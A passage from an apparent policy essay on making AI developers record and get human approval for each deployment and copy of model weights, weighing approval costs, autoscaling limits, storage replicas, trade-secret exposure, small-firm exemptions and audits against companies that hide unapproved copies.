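People's time is a much stronger one. If someone had to spend one minute approving each of those 50,000 daily launches, the developer would need about 104 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day. The law could avoid this by having a person approve each deployment order and its maximum number of instances, while software records each start with a reference to that approval. An inspector could then compare the number running with the number a person allowed, though the records would not show that anyone had thought about a particular instance.

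Automatic scaling makes the approved maximum number of instances important. If demand doubles overnight, the software may raise the number of instances from 200 to 400 before anyone can approve the increase. A company could get approval for 400 in advance, but to avoid interruptions, companies might routinely ask for far more than they expect to use. A regulator could discourage this by asking approvers to justify limits well above normal use, or by requiring a new approval when use passes a set level.

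Storage systems often keep several replicas of each file in case a disk fails, so a training run that saves 50 checkpoints, with three replicas of each, leaves 150 stored copies that nobody specifically asked for. Recording every replica would add little, so a legislature could follow the EU code of practice and require a list of the devices and locations that hold the weights. It could then require approval for deliberate copies to a new place and exempt routine backups within an approved one.

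Launch records would also contain trade secrets. Competitors could use them to work out how many processors a company has, which models are popular and when customers use them. Thieves could use them to find every place that holds the weights. These risks are good reasons not to publish the records or collect them all in one government database, but weaker reasons not to keep them, because the company could store them itself, send an outside witness only hashes, and let inspectors read the entries on request. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep a company's logs confidential when they obtain them.

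The cost would fall hardest on small companies, and it would be hard to apply a duty to everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Legislators could limit the duty to large developers. The Great American AI Act draft, for example, applies to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. But people outside those companies could still run unrecorded copies of a powerful model.

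A dishonest company could also leave an unapproved copy out of its records, so the duty would need checks against outside records such as a cloud provider's bills. Without these checks, honest companies would bear most of the burden, and an inspector would learn little about dishonest ones.
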